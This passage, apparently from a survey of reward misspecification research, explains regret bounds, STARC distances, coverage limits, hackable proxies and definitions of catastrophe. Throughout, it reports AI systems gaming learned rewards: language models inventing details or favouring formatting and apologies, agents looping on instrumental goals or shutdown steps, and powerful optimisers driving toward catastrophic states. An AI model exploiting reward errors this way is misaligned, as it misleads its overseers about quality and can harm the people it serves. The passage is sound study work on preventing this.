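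Their alternative is a family of distances called STARC, for Standardised Reward Comparison:

1. Put each reward function into a standard form that removes both shaping and any shifting of reward among the possible next states of an action.
2. Divide it by a measure of its size, such as the difference between the highest and lowest values that any policy can achieve.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

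For the first step, one option is to choose a fixed reference policy, π, and calculate

c(r)(s, a) = E[ r(s, a, S′) + γ V(S′) ] − V(s),

where S′ is the next state and V(s) is the value of following π from s. The result is how much better or worse it is to take action a first than to follow π from the start. In the courtyard, let the reference policy take the service road. Judged by r*, the standard reward for setting off along the path is 8.1 − 7.29 = 0.81, and for entering the flower bed it is 4 − 7.29 = −3.29. Shaping leaves both numbers unchanged because it takes 2 off every route. If the designer forgets the flowers, however, the second number becomes 9 − 7.29 = 1.71, so the error is plain to see.

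The regret bound is

V(π₁; r*) − V(π₂; r*) ≤ U × (max V − min V) × STARC distance,

for any two policies such that r̂ rates π₂ at least as highly as π₁. The maximum and minimum are over all policies, judged by r*. The constant U depends on the environment and the chosen distance, but not on the rewards. Skalse and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound: for some such pair of policies, the loss is at least another constant times the same range and distance. A small STARC distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a low worst-case regret. Any other distance with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

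We can picture each policy as a point whose coordinates measure how often it makes each move, with later moves counting for less. A reward function is then a direction, and its best policy is the point farthest in that direction. STARC essentially measures the angle between two such directions, ignoring any part of a reward that no policy can affect.

Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small, randomly generated environments. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a comparable version of STARC. In a larger task with a simulated robot arm, they had to estimate the distances by sampling. The estimates ranked the rewards correctly, but the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was about 0.9, when the true distance was zero. A developer could use such estimates to rank candidate rewards but not to calculate the regret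 bound.

STARC also depends on the environment, so in the fenced courtyard the STARC distance between r* and the objective that ignores flowers is zero. Skalse and colleagues suggest calculating it for the environment where the system will operate, which requires the designer to know that environment or at least be able to simulate it.

### When large errors do no harm

STARC's lower bound concerns the worst pair of policies, so a system can behave well despite a large distance. For example, the robot with a flower penalty of −1 still takes the path. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) studies when such reward errors are harmless, even if they are much larger than the differences between the options.

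In their example, a system repeatedly chooses between two options, or "arms", worth 20 and 18. It can represent only values in the ratio 3 to 1, so it estimates 3θ for the first arm and θ for the second, and adjusts θ to fit what it observes. Its closest possible estimates are 28.5 and 9.5, each wrong by 8.5, although the arms differ by only 2. But θ always ends up between 20/3 and 18, depending on how often the system has tried each arm, so the system always correctly chooses the first arm and has no regret.

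If the arms were worth 1 and 6 instead, the closest fit would be 5.25 and 1.75. The error would be 4.25, half as large as before, but the system would choose the first arm and lose 5 each time. The loss depends on whether the errors change which option ranks highest.

Banerjee and Gopalan define a "robust region" of true rewards for which the estimates pick the best arm no matter how often the system has tried each one. In the example, the region includes every case in which the first arm is worth more than the second and both are worth more than zero. They prove that if the true rewards are inside the region, not on its edge, two standard learning algorithms with noisy observations have a total regret that grows only as the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. They extend the idea to MDPs with a fixed number of stages, under the stricter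 condition that good choices at each stage lead to correct estimates of the best action at the stage before. A designer who relies on any of these results has to know that r* lies in the robust region, which already requires some knowledge of which options are best.

The training process can also make errors harmless. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses policy gradient, the usual way of training language models by reinforcement learning, and finds that rewarding an answer too little usually does little damage unless that answer is one of the best. Errors about answers that the model hardly ever gives also have little effect, but in the proof, the probability that counts as negligible shrinks exponentially with training time, so an error that is harmless in a short training run may not be harmless in a long one.

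Some reward errors even help. Suppose a model gives a fully correct answer, worth a reward of 1, with probability 0.01 and a partly correct answer, worth 0.5, with probability 0.3. Any other answer is worth 0, so the average reward is 0.16. In the simplest version of Shang and colleagues' model, training pushes an answer up at a rate equal to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. That rate is 0.0084 for the fully correct answer and 0.102 for the partly correct one, so training mostly reinforces the partly correct answer. If the reward wrongly scores partly correct answers 0, the average falls to 0.01 and only the fully correct answer is pushed up. This analysis covers a simplified model that answers a single prompt, although the researchers also found related effects when training real language models.

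### Close in every state the system could reach

Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage to defeat their own method. It matches the true reward everywhere in the maze except near one spot behind the wall, where the reward is higher than at the goal. Mirage is only 0.017 from the true reward when the distance is measured on random moves, and 0.00005 when it is measured on an expert's moves, because the expert has no reason to go near that spot. Yet agents trained on Mirage scored −30, about as badly as those trained on the worst of the learned rewards. Only a mixture of random and expert moves, which often led round the wall and then away from the goal, gave a large distance, 0.397.

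The proof of the basic bound shows why such an error is so damaging. Its first line requires only that r̂ does not undervalue the states that π* visits by more than ε, and its third only that r̂ does not overvalue the states that π̂ visits by more than ε. An excessive penalty on flowers therefore does no harm as long as the best route avoids them. But π̂ is chosen using r̂, including its errors, so a system that maximises r̂ will tend to visit the states that r̂ overvalues. A designer may know where a good policy would go, but usually cannot know in advance where π̂ will go. The guarantee therefore requires r̂ to be close to r* in every state the system could reach, including those that become reachable when someone removes a fence. An error that is small only on average over the training data does not meet this condition.

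## Why a small average error can still cause a large loss

Developers cannot check a learned reward in every situation a system could reach, so they compare it with human judgements on a sample and report an average, such as the mean error or the share of comparisons where the two agree. This average measures the reward's accuracy only on the sample, but a system that maximises the reward may reach situations that the sample does not include.

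### The robot and the pond

Suppose there is a pond one step from the depot. Driving into it ruins the robot, so r* gives −10 for that move and nothing afterwards. The designer learns a reward from camera images of 10,000 recorded moves. The learned reward equals r* everywhere except at the pond, where it gives 10, the same as for reaching the office, because the water reflects the office sign. Only one of the 10,000 recorded moves ended in the pond.

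The average error over the data is 20/10,000 = 0.002. If no state had a larger error than that, the uniform bound of the previous section would limit regret to 0.04. But r̂ assigns 10 to the pond and 8.1 to the paved path, so the robot drives into the water. Its regret is 8.1 − (−10) = 18.1. Further testing would probably not have helped, because 1,000 new images from the same source would have about a 90% chance of including no picture of the pond.

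Researchers call it an error-regret mismatch when the error on the data is low but the resulting policy has high regret. Whether this can occur depends on whether we fix the data distribution or the size of the error first.

Start with a fixed distribution in which every reachable state makes up at least a share p of the data. The error in any one state is then at most the average error divided by p, and the uniform bound gives

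regret ≤ 2 × average error / (p(1 − γ)).

With p = 0.0001 and γ = 0.9, an average error of 0.000005 guarantees a regret of at most 1. So if a distribution covers every reachable state, a low enough average error is safe, although the error here is 400 times lower than the one that led to the pond.

The guarantee no longer holds if we fix the error first. An average error of 0.000005 still allows the same mistake about the pond if only one recorded move in 4 million ends there. If no recorded move ends there, the average error is zero even though the mistake remains. A designer who knows only the average error therefore can't tell how large the regret could be.

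Developers of language models usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which makes a mismatch less likely but doesn't rule it out. Suppose the starting model gives a harmful answer with probability 0.0001, and r̂ wrongly scores that answer 1 and every other answer 0.5. The best compromise between reward and penalty is found by multiplying each answer's starting probability by e^(r̂/λ), where λ is the penalty's weight, and then rescaling so the probabilities sum to 1. The harmful answer's probability rises to 1.5% with λ = 0.1 and to 69% with λ = 0.05. Doubling the harmful answer's lead in score would have the same effect as halving λ, so a penalty strong enough for one error may be too weak for a larger one.

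### Coverage and the √(Cε) bound

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, express the role of the data in a formula. In their setting, a system receives a prompt, gives one answer and collects one reward. The training data consist of an older policy's answers to similar prompts, with a rating for each. The coverage coefficient of a new policy π is

C(π) = the average over prompts of 1 / (the probability that the older policy gives π's answer).

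If the older policy gives each of π's answers one time in ten, C is 10. A larger C means worse coverage. The approximation error, ε, is the smallest average squared gap between r* and any reward function the learner can represent.

The worst-case loss is of order √(Cε). To see why, suppose the answers that matter make up a share 1/C of the data, and r̂ is wrong by g on them and right on all others. The average squared error is then ε = g²/C, so g = √(Cε). A system that chooses one of those answers because of the error can lose about g.

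Take rewards between 0 and 1 and a typical error of 0.001, so that ε is one in a million. Leaving out constants:

| Coverage coefficient C | √(Cε) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.003 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 |

In the last row, an error of a thousandth of the reward range can lead to a loss of a tenth of it.

Lee and colleagues prove that no learning method can avoid a loss of this order in every case. For suitably small ε and enough data, they construct a problem in which the expected regret of any method is, for some possible r*, at least

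(1/48) × ( √(Cε) + R √(C log₂|F| / N) ),

where R is the maximum reward, |F| is the number of reward functions the learner can choose from, and N is the number of rated answers. More ratings shrink the second term but not the first.

The formula's constant reduces the 0.1 in the table to 0.002. A separate upper bound on the loss is 2√(C − 1) times the typical error in the learned differences between answers to the same prompt. If that error is also 0.001, the upper bound is 0.2. The formula is therefore more useful for predicting how losses grow than how large they are. If coverage gets a hundred times worse, the worst-case loss gets about ten times larger.

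The upper bound also depends on how the system uses r̂. If the system always picks the top-scoring answer, C must account for every answer that some candidate reward function would rank first. A cautious system that penalises poorly covered policies needs good coverage of only the best policy. This is easier to arrange because designers often have some idea of what good behaviour looks like.

The lower bound relies on an artificial construction in which each prompt has a common answer and a rare one. On some prompts the rare answer is slightly better or slightly worse, but every reward function the learner can represent scores the two equally. The number of such prompts can grow with the size of the dataset, so the learner never sees any one prompt often enough to learn which answer is better. The result does not rule out learning the right answers to a fixed list of prompts from unlimited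 data.

Reducing the average error can even make a system's choices worse. Another example from Lee and colleagues has two prompts and two answers, A and B. A is better by 0.125 on both prompts, but every answer to the first prompt earns an extra 0.75. The older policy gave B three times out of four on the first prompt and A three times out of four on the second. The learner has two candidate reward functions. One gets the difference between A and B right but leaves out the bonus, and its average squared error is 0.28. The other ranks B above A, because B appeared mostly on the prompt where both answers scored well, and its error is 0.11. A learner that fits the ratings directly picks the second function, and the resulting system always gives B, the worse answer. If the learner instead fits differences between answers to the same prompt, the bonus cancels and it picks the first function.

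### Rewards that can never mislead

Low average error is clearly too weak a requirement. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, study a much stronger one. They call two reward functions hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

V(π; r̂) < V(π′; r̂) and V(π; r*) > V(π′; r*).

Switching from π to π′ raises the proxy value but lowers the true value, which is the designer's own standard. If no such pair of policies exists, the two rewards are unhackable, and no improvement on the proxy can reduce the true value.

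In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the proxy and the true reward form a hackable pair, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, which is worth twice as much to the owner. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom equally and ignores the kitchen, the pair is unhackable, because no choice of rooms ranks higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. This holds even though the proxy omits a third of what the owner wants.

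This safety depends on the robot never acting at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the kitchen, which is worth 1 to the owner and 0 on the proxy. Another tosses a coin and cleans the attic on heads and nothing on tails, which is worth 0.5 on average both to the owner and on the proxy. The coin-tossing policy scores higher on the proxy even though it is worth less to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every finite MDP. If all policies are allowed, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank policies identically or one of them is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value. We can see why by picturing each policy as a point and each reward function as a direction. Suppose the proxy increases towards the north and the true reward towards the north-east. A small step to the west-north-west increases the proxy and decreases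 the true reward. Whenever the two directions differ, some step has this effect, and if the starting policy has room on every side, a small enough step leads to another possible policy.

Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't help, because some of them can still be changed slightly in any direction without leaving that group. But if the list of policies is finite and they differ in how often they visit each state, every reward function has an unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. The cleaning robot that never decides by coin toss is an example of this finite case.

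Nearly every proxy fails this test, so failing it is weak evidence of danger. The definition treats a tiny loss the same as a ruinous one. It also counts policies that score well on the true reward but poorly on the proxy, which training on the proxy may never find. Skalse and colleagues point out, for example, that a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change along the way. Still, the theorem rules out a guarantee that every training step that improves a simplified reward will also serve the designer's wider goals.

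Later definitions are weaker. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares only two policies, a reference policy and the best policy for the repaired reward, and proves that the repaired reward is unhackable for that pair. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) requires a proxy to correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, and calls it hackable if the policy that maximises it scores too low on the true reward, for example lower than typical human driving. The proxy can still be arbitrarily wrong in places the base policy rarely visits. If 30% of the recorded moves in the courtyard end at the office and nearly all the others earn nothing, the reward that sends the robot into the pond has a correlation of 0.999 with r*.

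### Means treated as ends

The mistake about the pond came from a coincidence of light and water. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies a much more natural mistake, rewarding a step towards a goal as if the step were valuable in itself.

The example has three states: a common state with a reward of 0, an instrumental goal with a reward of −1, and a terminal goal with a large reward, M. The agent can stay or try to move on, and it must pass through the instrumental goal to reach the terminal one. After the terminal goal, it returns to the common state, where attempts to move on rarely succeed. A policy's score is its average reward per step, with no discounting.

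Let M be 100 and the chance of leaving the common state be 1% per attempt. An agent that always tries to move spends an average of 100 steps per cycle in the common state and one in each of the other two, for a total of 102. It earns 99 per cycle, or 0.97 per step, which is the most any policy can earn.

Now suppose the proxy gives the instrumental goal 1 instead of −1 and is otherwise correct:

| Policy | Average reward per step, judged by r̂ | Judged by r* |
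|---|---|---|
| Always try to move | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Go to the instrumental goal and stay there | 1 | −1 |

The agent that maximises r̂ stays at the instrumental goal forever and earns −1 per step, the lowest average any policy can have. The error is only 2, while the main reward is 100. If the designer tested r̂ on the behaviour of a competent agent, which spends one step in 102 at the instrumental goal, the average error would be about 0.02.

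Marklund and colleagues define this mistake in general as a blend. Up to scale and a constant,

r̂ = (1 − β) r* + β V*,

where V*(s) measures how much reward the best policy can expect from state s onwards, compared with its long-run average, and β is the degree of conflation. With the numbers above, a β of just over 2% is enough to trap the agent. They prove that for any fixed β, however small, the agent ends up with the worst possible average once M is large enough and the common state is hard enough to leave. Potential shaping avoids this trap, because without discounting it pays nothing for staying in a promising state.

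Conflation can enter through human feedback. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and be thinking of her health. The standard method of learning from comparisons assumes that people judge a short clip of behaviour only by the rewards in it, but people also consider where the clip leads. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people do this perfectly and compare single steps, the method, given unlimited data, learns V* (up to a constant) instead of r*. In their example, this leads to the worst outcome for any M slightly above 1. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of V* and r*.

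In lecture notes, Van Roy describes one remedy, which is to assume that people score a clip by its rewards plus the value of its final state, and to learn the reward and value functions from their choices. This separates means from ends only if the assumption matches how people choose.

The theorem covers only the three-state example, but its two main conditions are common. A very rewarding state must be hard to revisit, and a promising but unrewarding state must be easy to stay in. Both conditions held when researchers trained an agent to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge on a reward learned from human feedback. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

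Marklund and colleagues also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for gradually longer. A reward learned from their transcripts would probably give credit for each short success, while a cured patient leaves and produces no further credit. The policy that earns the most reward might therefore be to repeat the one-minute exercise indefinitely. Similarly, if the designer wants a system to shut itself down and the learned reward gives credit for steps towards shutdown, the system may earn the most reward by repeating those steps without ever finishing.

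### How often this happens in practice

One objection is that researchers chose these examples because they go wrong, and that most errors of the same size would do less damage. The examples also assume that the system finds the best policy for r̂, whereas real training starts from an existing policy and changes it gradually. Shang and colleagues showed that errors about answers a model hardly ever gives have little effect over a limited period of training. Similarly, a robot that learns only by trial and error might never enter the pond and so never discover the false reward. But this protection depends on how the system searches. A robot that plans with a map and the learned reward can work out, without entering the pond, that it scores well.

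A reward model's test accuracy also partly predicts how well a policy optimised against it will perform. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of wrong labels, then treated each in turn as the true reward and the others as proxies. The rank correlation between a proxy's test accuracy and the resulting policy's performance was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. It was 0.61 for reinforcement learning, which changes behaviour more. Proxies with similar accuracy still led to quite different regrets. For reinforcement learning, the most informative tests compared very good answers with middling ones, which fits the idea that accuracy matters most on the kinds of answers the optimised policy produces.

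More recent work suggests the same. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that its benchmark strongly predicted best-of-n results, but reinforcement learning results also depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same family of models. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reward models that reason before scoring beat simpler ones on validation tests, but the advantage shrinks and often reverses once a policy trains against them. Shang and colleagues designed accuracy measures that give more weight to the errors most harmful to training. These measures usually predicted language models' final performance better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

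The most direct measurements come from Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They trained small language models, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, on learned rewards and used the average of two larger reward models as a stand-in for true quality. After putting both scores on the same scale, they calculated

unbacked share = 1 − (gain in true quality) / (gain in learned reward).

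After 600 training steps, this share was between 41% and 66%, depending on the combination of policy and reward model. In the run that Wang and colleagues describe in most detail, it was 7% at step 50 and 39% at step 600. True quality had stopped improving by then, but across the main runs it ended at most 0.1 standard deviations below its peak. Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of a larger drop to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. In single runs with other penalties, the drop was 0.067 with a weak penalty and at most 0.007 with stronger ones.

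On ordinary prompts, then, the reply holds up fairly well: much of the apparent gain was false, but the models did not become much worse. The results looked different on questions that were rare in the training prompts. Wang and colleagues asked about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that do not exist, and also put 300 ordinary factual questions to the models. They had trained the policies on two reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, with the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, 79.8%:

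| | Before reinforcement learning | After training on the Qwen reward | After training on the Llama reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen policy invents details about nonexistent things | 83% | 97% | 17% |
| Llama policy invents details about nonexistent things | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Qwen policy leaves factual questions unanswered | 10% | 10% | 67% |
| Llama policy leaves factual questions unanswered | 21% | 10% | 98% |

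Neither reward model checked facts. The Qwen reward model gave high scores to confident detail, and the Llama reward model came to favour answers that explained how to look something up. So two reward models with the same average accuracy produced nearly opposite faults, neither of which showed in the accuracy figure.

Similar habits appear elsewhere. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. Wang and colleagues also examined three series of publicly released models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Structured formatting, the habit with the largest unbacked gain under the Qwen reward, became 15 to 24 percentage points more common when developers trained these models on preferences.

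None of this gives a rate for deployed systems, and nobody appears to have published one. Wang and colleagues measured their percentages on small models, using a learned stand-in for true quality. If the two larger reward models miss some of the same errors as the smaller ones, the measured unbacked share is too low.

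## What counts as a catastrophe and which errors cause one

The safety condition limits the probability of goals in the catastrophic set, C(r*), but we have not yet specified the catastrophe threshold. We cannot use regret to set it, because regret compares a result only with the best possible one. A result with high regret can be either disappointing or harmful.

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund and colleagues argue that the worst possible result is also a poor reference point, because it is what a capable agent would achieve if it set out to harm the designer. The usual worry about misaligned AI is that a system will do great damage while pursuing some other goal. They compare this to people cutting down a rainforest, which is catastrophic for the animals but arguably much better for them than deliberate torture.

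### Baseline value and orthogonal value

Marklund and colleagues propose two other reference points. One is baseline value, V∅, which is the expected value, judged by r*, if nobody deploys the agent, including the value of whatever people would do without it. An agent that achieves less than this does harm, but the harm may be slight, as when a robot knocks over a vase.

Orthogonal value, V⊥, is the expected value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what the designer wants. Formally, this course of events is a random sequence of states that is independent of r* and has the simplest probability distribution, meaning the one the shortest computer program can describe. Such a program might pick every state at random, or keep the world in one easily described state forever.

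Events in the real world are not like this, even without the agent, because people have long arranged the world to suit themselves and will continue to do so. Evolution has also fitted people's wants to their surroundings. For example, people need oxygen and the air contains it, although nobody put it there for them. Orthogonal value is what would be left without any of these advantages.

An expected value V is η-catastrophic, for some η (eta) between 0 and 1, if

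V ≤ η V⊥ + (1 − η) V∅.

So η measures how far the agent lowers value from the baseline, as a fraction of the gap between baseline and orthogonal value. At η = 1, the agent has left the world no better for the designer than an arbitrary one. Unlike regret, η has a natural unit. Tripling r* triples both reference values and the agent's value, so η stays the same.

### A small grid and a large city

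Marklund and colleagues calculate both values for a 48-by-48 grid whose edges wrap around, where each square is a state. One square is the best and another the worst. Reward is close to 1 near the best square, close to −1 near the worst, and close to 0 far from both. The designer is initially uncertain about r* and considers every square equally likely to be the best, and equally likely to be the worst. The expected reward of any square is therefore 0. The value of any course of events that is independent of r* is also 0, so orthogonal value is 0.

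Baseline value is higher because people have already been working toward the best square, so the starting position tends to be near it. Without the agent, the position moves one square closer with probability 0.8 at each step. With γ = 0.9, staying at the starting position forever would be worth about 4.1, and the expected improvement adds about 3.7, so baseline value is about 7.8. An agent worth 3.9, half the baseline, is 0.5-catastrophic.

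An agent that keeps the position where it is gets 4.1, which is 47% of the way down to orthogonal value. It prevents all the progress people would have made, even though it destroys nothing. Keeping things as they are is therefore different from deploying nothing. The idle robot in the courtyard does no harm only because it doesn't stop anyone else from working.

Marklund and colleagues also discuss an example in Minecraft, a computer game in which players build things out of blocks, because a bad position on a grid would not count as a catastrophe. In this example, a designer has an ideal city in mind and also detests some cities, perhaps because of a phobia of spiders and buildings that look like them. People have been working on the city for a long time when the designer considers deploying an AI to help.

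Suppose the game world has a billion cells, each of which can hold any of 440 kinds of block. A Python program can give every arrangement the same probability with the 12-symbol expression 1/440**10**9. An arrangement picked this way would almost certainly contain no parks or sophisticated buildings, so the city would be gone. Other distributions may be simpler still, such as one that fills the whole world with air. But a program that made a good city would likely have to describe some of its features, and it is hard to see how 12 symbols could describe those, or spider-shaped buildings. This informal argument suggests that orthogonal value is far below baseline value but far above the worst possible value.

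### What the definition depends on

Which distribution is simplest depends on the programming language. Marklund and colleagues prove that, in any language, a simple distribution cannot put much probability on a particular complex state. Each extra symbol in the state's description divides the upper limit on its probability by the size of the alphabet. But which states count as complex also depends on the language. If a language had a one-symbol command for the designer's ideal city, that city would count as simple, and orthogonal value could be excellent. They consider such languages pathological and expect the conclusion to be the same in all commonly used ones. They leave open whether there is a deeper reason for this.

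The definition also depends on a prior, the probability distribution over r*, the environment and its starting state. If the designer suspected that the best square was in the top left corner, a simple course of events that stayed in that corner would have positive value. Marklund and colleagues base the prior on the beliefs of the designer or a third party, not the agent's. The agent's beliefs are part of what the designer built, so using them would let the agent help set the standard we judge it by.

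Baseline value must also be higher than orthogonal value, or the scale has no meaning. This assumption seems safe for most designers. It could fail for people whose surroundings are worse for them than a random arrangement, such as those living in a city that someone else had filled with giant spiders.

Other reference points have bigger problems. The value of acting at random is a common choice in reinforcement learning, but random actions change almost nothing in Minecraft and could be ruinous elsewhere. Marklund and colleagues first considered using the value that a highly competent agent would achieve while pursuing an unrelated goal. They dropped it because it relies on non-obvious facts about the environment. It would also have assumed much of what theorists want to find out, which is whether competent pursuit of an unrelated goal is catastrophic. An earlier paper by Marklund and colleagues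 compares performance with the "contemporary level", which an agent can attain without any information about r*.

We need to change the definition in one way before using it for K. The V in the formula is an average over everything the designer is uncertain about, including which system the project will produce, so it can hide rare disasters. One in a hundred of Designer B's projects ended in disaster, but their average value was −0.01. If baseline value is 0 and orthogonal value is −100, that average is only 0.0001-catastrophic. To define C(r*), we should therefore fix r* and apply the threshold to each possible implemented goal separately.

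### A test that a bad goal can pass

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines which errors in a goal are bad enough to put it in this set. It considers researchers who cannot make r̂ equal to r* but can guarantee that r̂ passes some test of similarity to r*. They then deploy the agent, and its power grows without limit. The paper studies whether a goal that passes the test can still lead to catastrophe.

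In this model, r* and r̂ give a value to each state of the world, and an "optimiser" is anything that shifts probability towards states that r̂ values highly. It takes a starting distribution that gives every state some chance, and an amount of optimising power, k. It must meet these conditions:

- With k = 0, the distribution does not change.
- As k increases, the expected value judged by r̂ never falls.
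- As k grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to states whose value, judged by r̂, is as close to the maximum as we like.
- The expected value judged by r̂ also approaches that maximum. If values are bounded, this follows from the previous condition.

Cross and colleagues also use the term "η-catastrophic", but their η is a level of value rather than a fraction, so we write it as ν (nu) here. A goal r̂ is ν-catastrophic if, for every optimiser and every starting distribution, the expected value judged by r* ends up at or below ν as power grows without limit. It is "catastrophic" if the expected value approaches the lowest value of any state. A lower ν is worse, the reverse of η in the first definition. In the grid example, a value that is 0.5-catastrophic in the first sense corresponds to ν = 3.9.

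Marklund and colleagues object that ν isn't tied to any reference value. If ν were just below the best possible value, a mildly disappointing outcome would count as a partial catastrophe. We can avoid this by setting ν to the threshold ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅. The full catastrophes of Cross and colleagues then belong to C(r*) for every η, because the worst possible value can't be higher than orthogonal value.

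### One wrong state is enough

Suppose a railway junction has two switches, an AI system controls both, and two trains are approaching. The trains crash if both turn.

| State | Value judged by r* | Value judged by r̂ |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

r̂ is right about three states out of four, but a powerful optimiser will choose the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that this is possible in every finite world where r* gives different values to at least two states and gives no state the maximum value of 1. The researchers' test limits the share of states about which r* and r̂ disagree. A catastrophic goal can pass as soon as the test allows one wrong state. To construct such a goal, we copy r* and change the value of the worst state to 1. Only a test that allows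 no errors at all rules this out. With 20 two-way switches there are 1,048,576 states, so even an error rate of one in a million would be too high.

The result changes if some states are perfect, with a value of 1. Raising the worst state's value to 1 then only ties it with the perfect states, and some optimisers would choose a perfect state instead. To be catastrophic for every optimiser, r̂ must also undervalue every perfect state. If r* takes at least three different values and m states are perfect, such a goal can pass only if the test allows m + 1 errors. A designer who considers many states perfect can therefore tolerate more mistakes. But a goal that ties the worst state with the perfect ones would pass a test that allows fewer errors, and some optimisers would still choose the worst state.

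These theorems describe what happens as power grows without limit, and results at lower power can look quite different. One of the optimisers that Cross and colleagues describe multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(k r̂) and rescales. This is the formula that gave the best compromise between a language model's reward and the penalty for moving away from the starting model, with k in place of 1/λ. If the crash starts with a probability of 0.001 and the other three states are equally likely, the results are:

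| Power, k | Probability of a crash | Expected value judged by r* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.7% | 0.87 |
| 50 | 31% | 0.62 |
| 100 | 98.5% | 0.01 |

Someone who watched the system only up to k = 10 would see it improving.

### Small errors almost everywhere and a large one somewhere

A finite list of states is a crude model, so Cross and colleagues also consider a continuous world, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Values range from 0 to 1, and both r* and r̂ must change without sudden jumps. The test samples states at random and requires r̂ to be within α of r* with probability greater than 1 − β. They prove that for every r*, however small α and β are, some catastrophic goal passes the test.

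The proof constructs one:

1. Start with r* and trim its extremes, so that every value lies between λ and 1 − λ, where λ is at most half of α. The states that are really best now score slightly less than 1.
2. Find a state where r* is 0 and add a narrow spike there that rises to 1.
3. Add a narrow dip to 0 at some other state, so that r̂ covers the whole range from 0 to 1.
4. Make the spike and the dip so narrow that the test has a chance of less than β of sampling either.

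The worst state is now the only one where r̂ equals 1, so a powerful enough optimiser will bring about something very close to it. If the world is one-dimensional, sampling is uniform, α = 0.01 and β = 0.001, the spike and the dip could each be just under 0.0005 wide. The pond in the courtyard was an example of this kind of error.

Always testing the worst state would help very little. It would rule out a spike there, but the spike could be at a neighbouring state that is almost as bad.

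Besides the specialist paper *Fragility of Value*, Winter Cross published a plainer account, *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* (2026), which points out that a different kind of test does exclude the worst goals. If r̂ is within ε of r* in every state, the state that r̂ ranks highest can fall short of the best by at most 2ε, for the same reason as in the uniform bound on regret. But Cross doubts that anyone could guarantee this closeness in practice, since a change in one tiny region can break it.

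### Goals that leave something out

Forgetting something is a more familiar mistake than a spike at the worst possible state, which looks contrived. In the 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined powerful AI systems whose designers forgot to mention boredom or consciousness. A system without boredom in its goals might fill the future with endless repetitions of one good experience, and one without consciousness in its goals might create a future with nobody there to experience it.

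Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell modelled such omissions in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. A person cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each, but the proxy covers only some of them. Limited resources force trade-offs among them. In one example, the owners of a website that recommends content care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of all four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The proxy includes only the first two, which are easier to measure.

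Suppose no attribute can fall below 0, and the site starts with high diversity and well-being:

| | Ad revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first and then leaves the owners worse off than when they started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the system could reduce it a little and use the resources to increase something that the proxy measures.

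How bad this is depends on how low the minimum is. Their second theorem applies when pushing the attributes far enough in any direction eventually becomes either impossible or worse than any level we choose. They call this condition compactness, the mathematical term for a set being closed and bounded. Under some further assumptions, it holds, for example, when each attribute matters less and less as it grows. If compactness holds and some omitted attribute can fall low enough, optimising the proxy eventually causes a loss larger than any amount we choose. This applies to every proxy that omits an attribute and rewards increases in every attribute it includes.

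Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), calls these "subset proxies" and points out that there are other kinds. A proxy may include everything that matters but weight it wrongly, as when someone doesn't know how much two things matter and simply adds them up. Or it may measure something that has no value itself but tends to occur with something that does. Neth still thinks subset proxies are worth studying, because people often leave out what they cannot measure.

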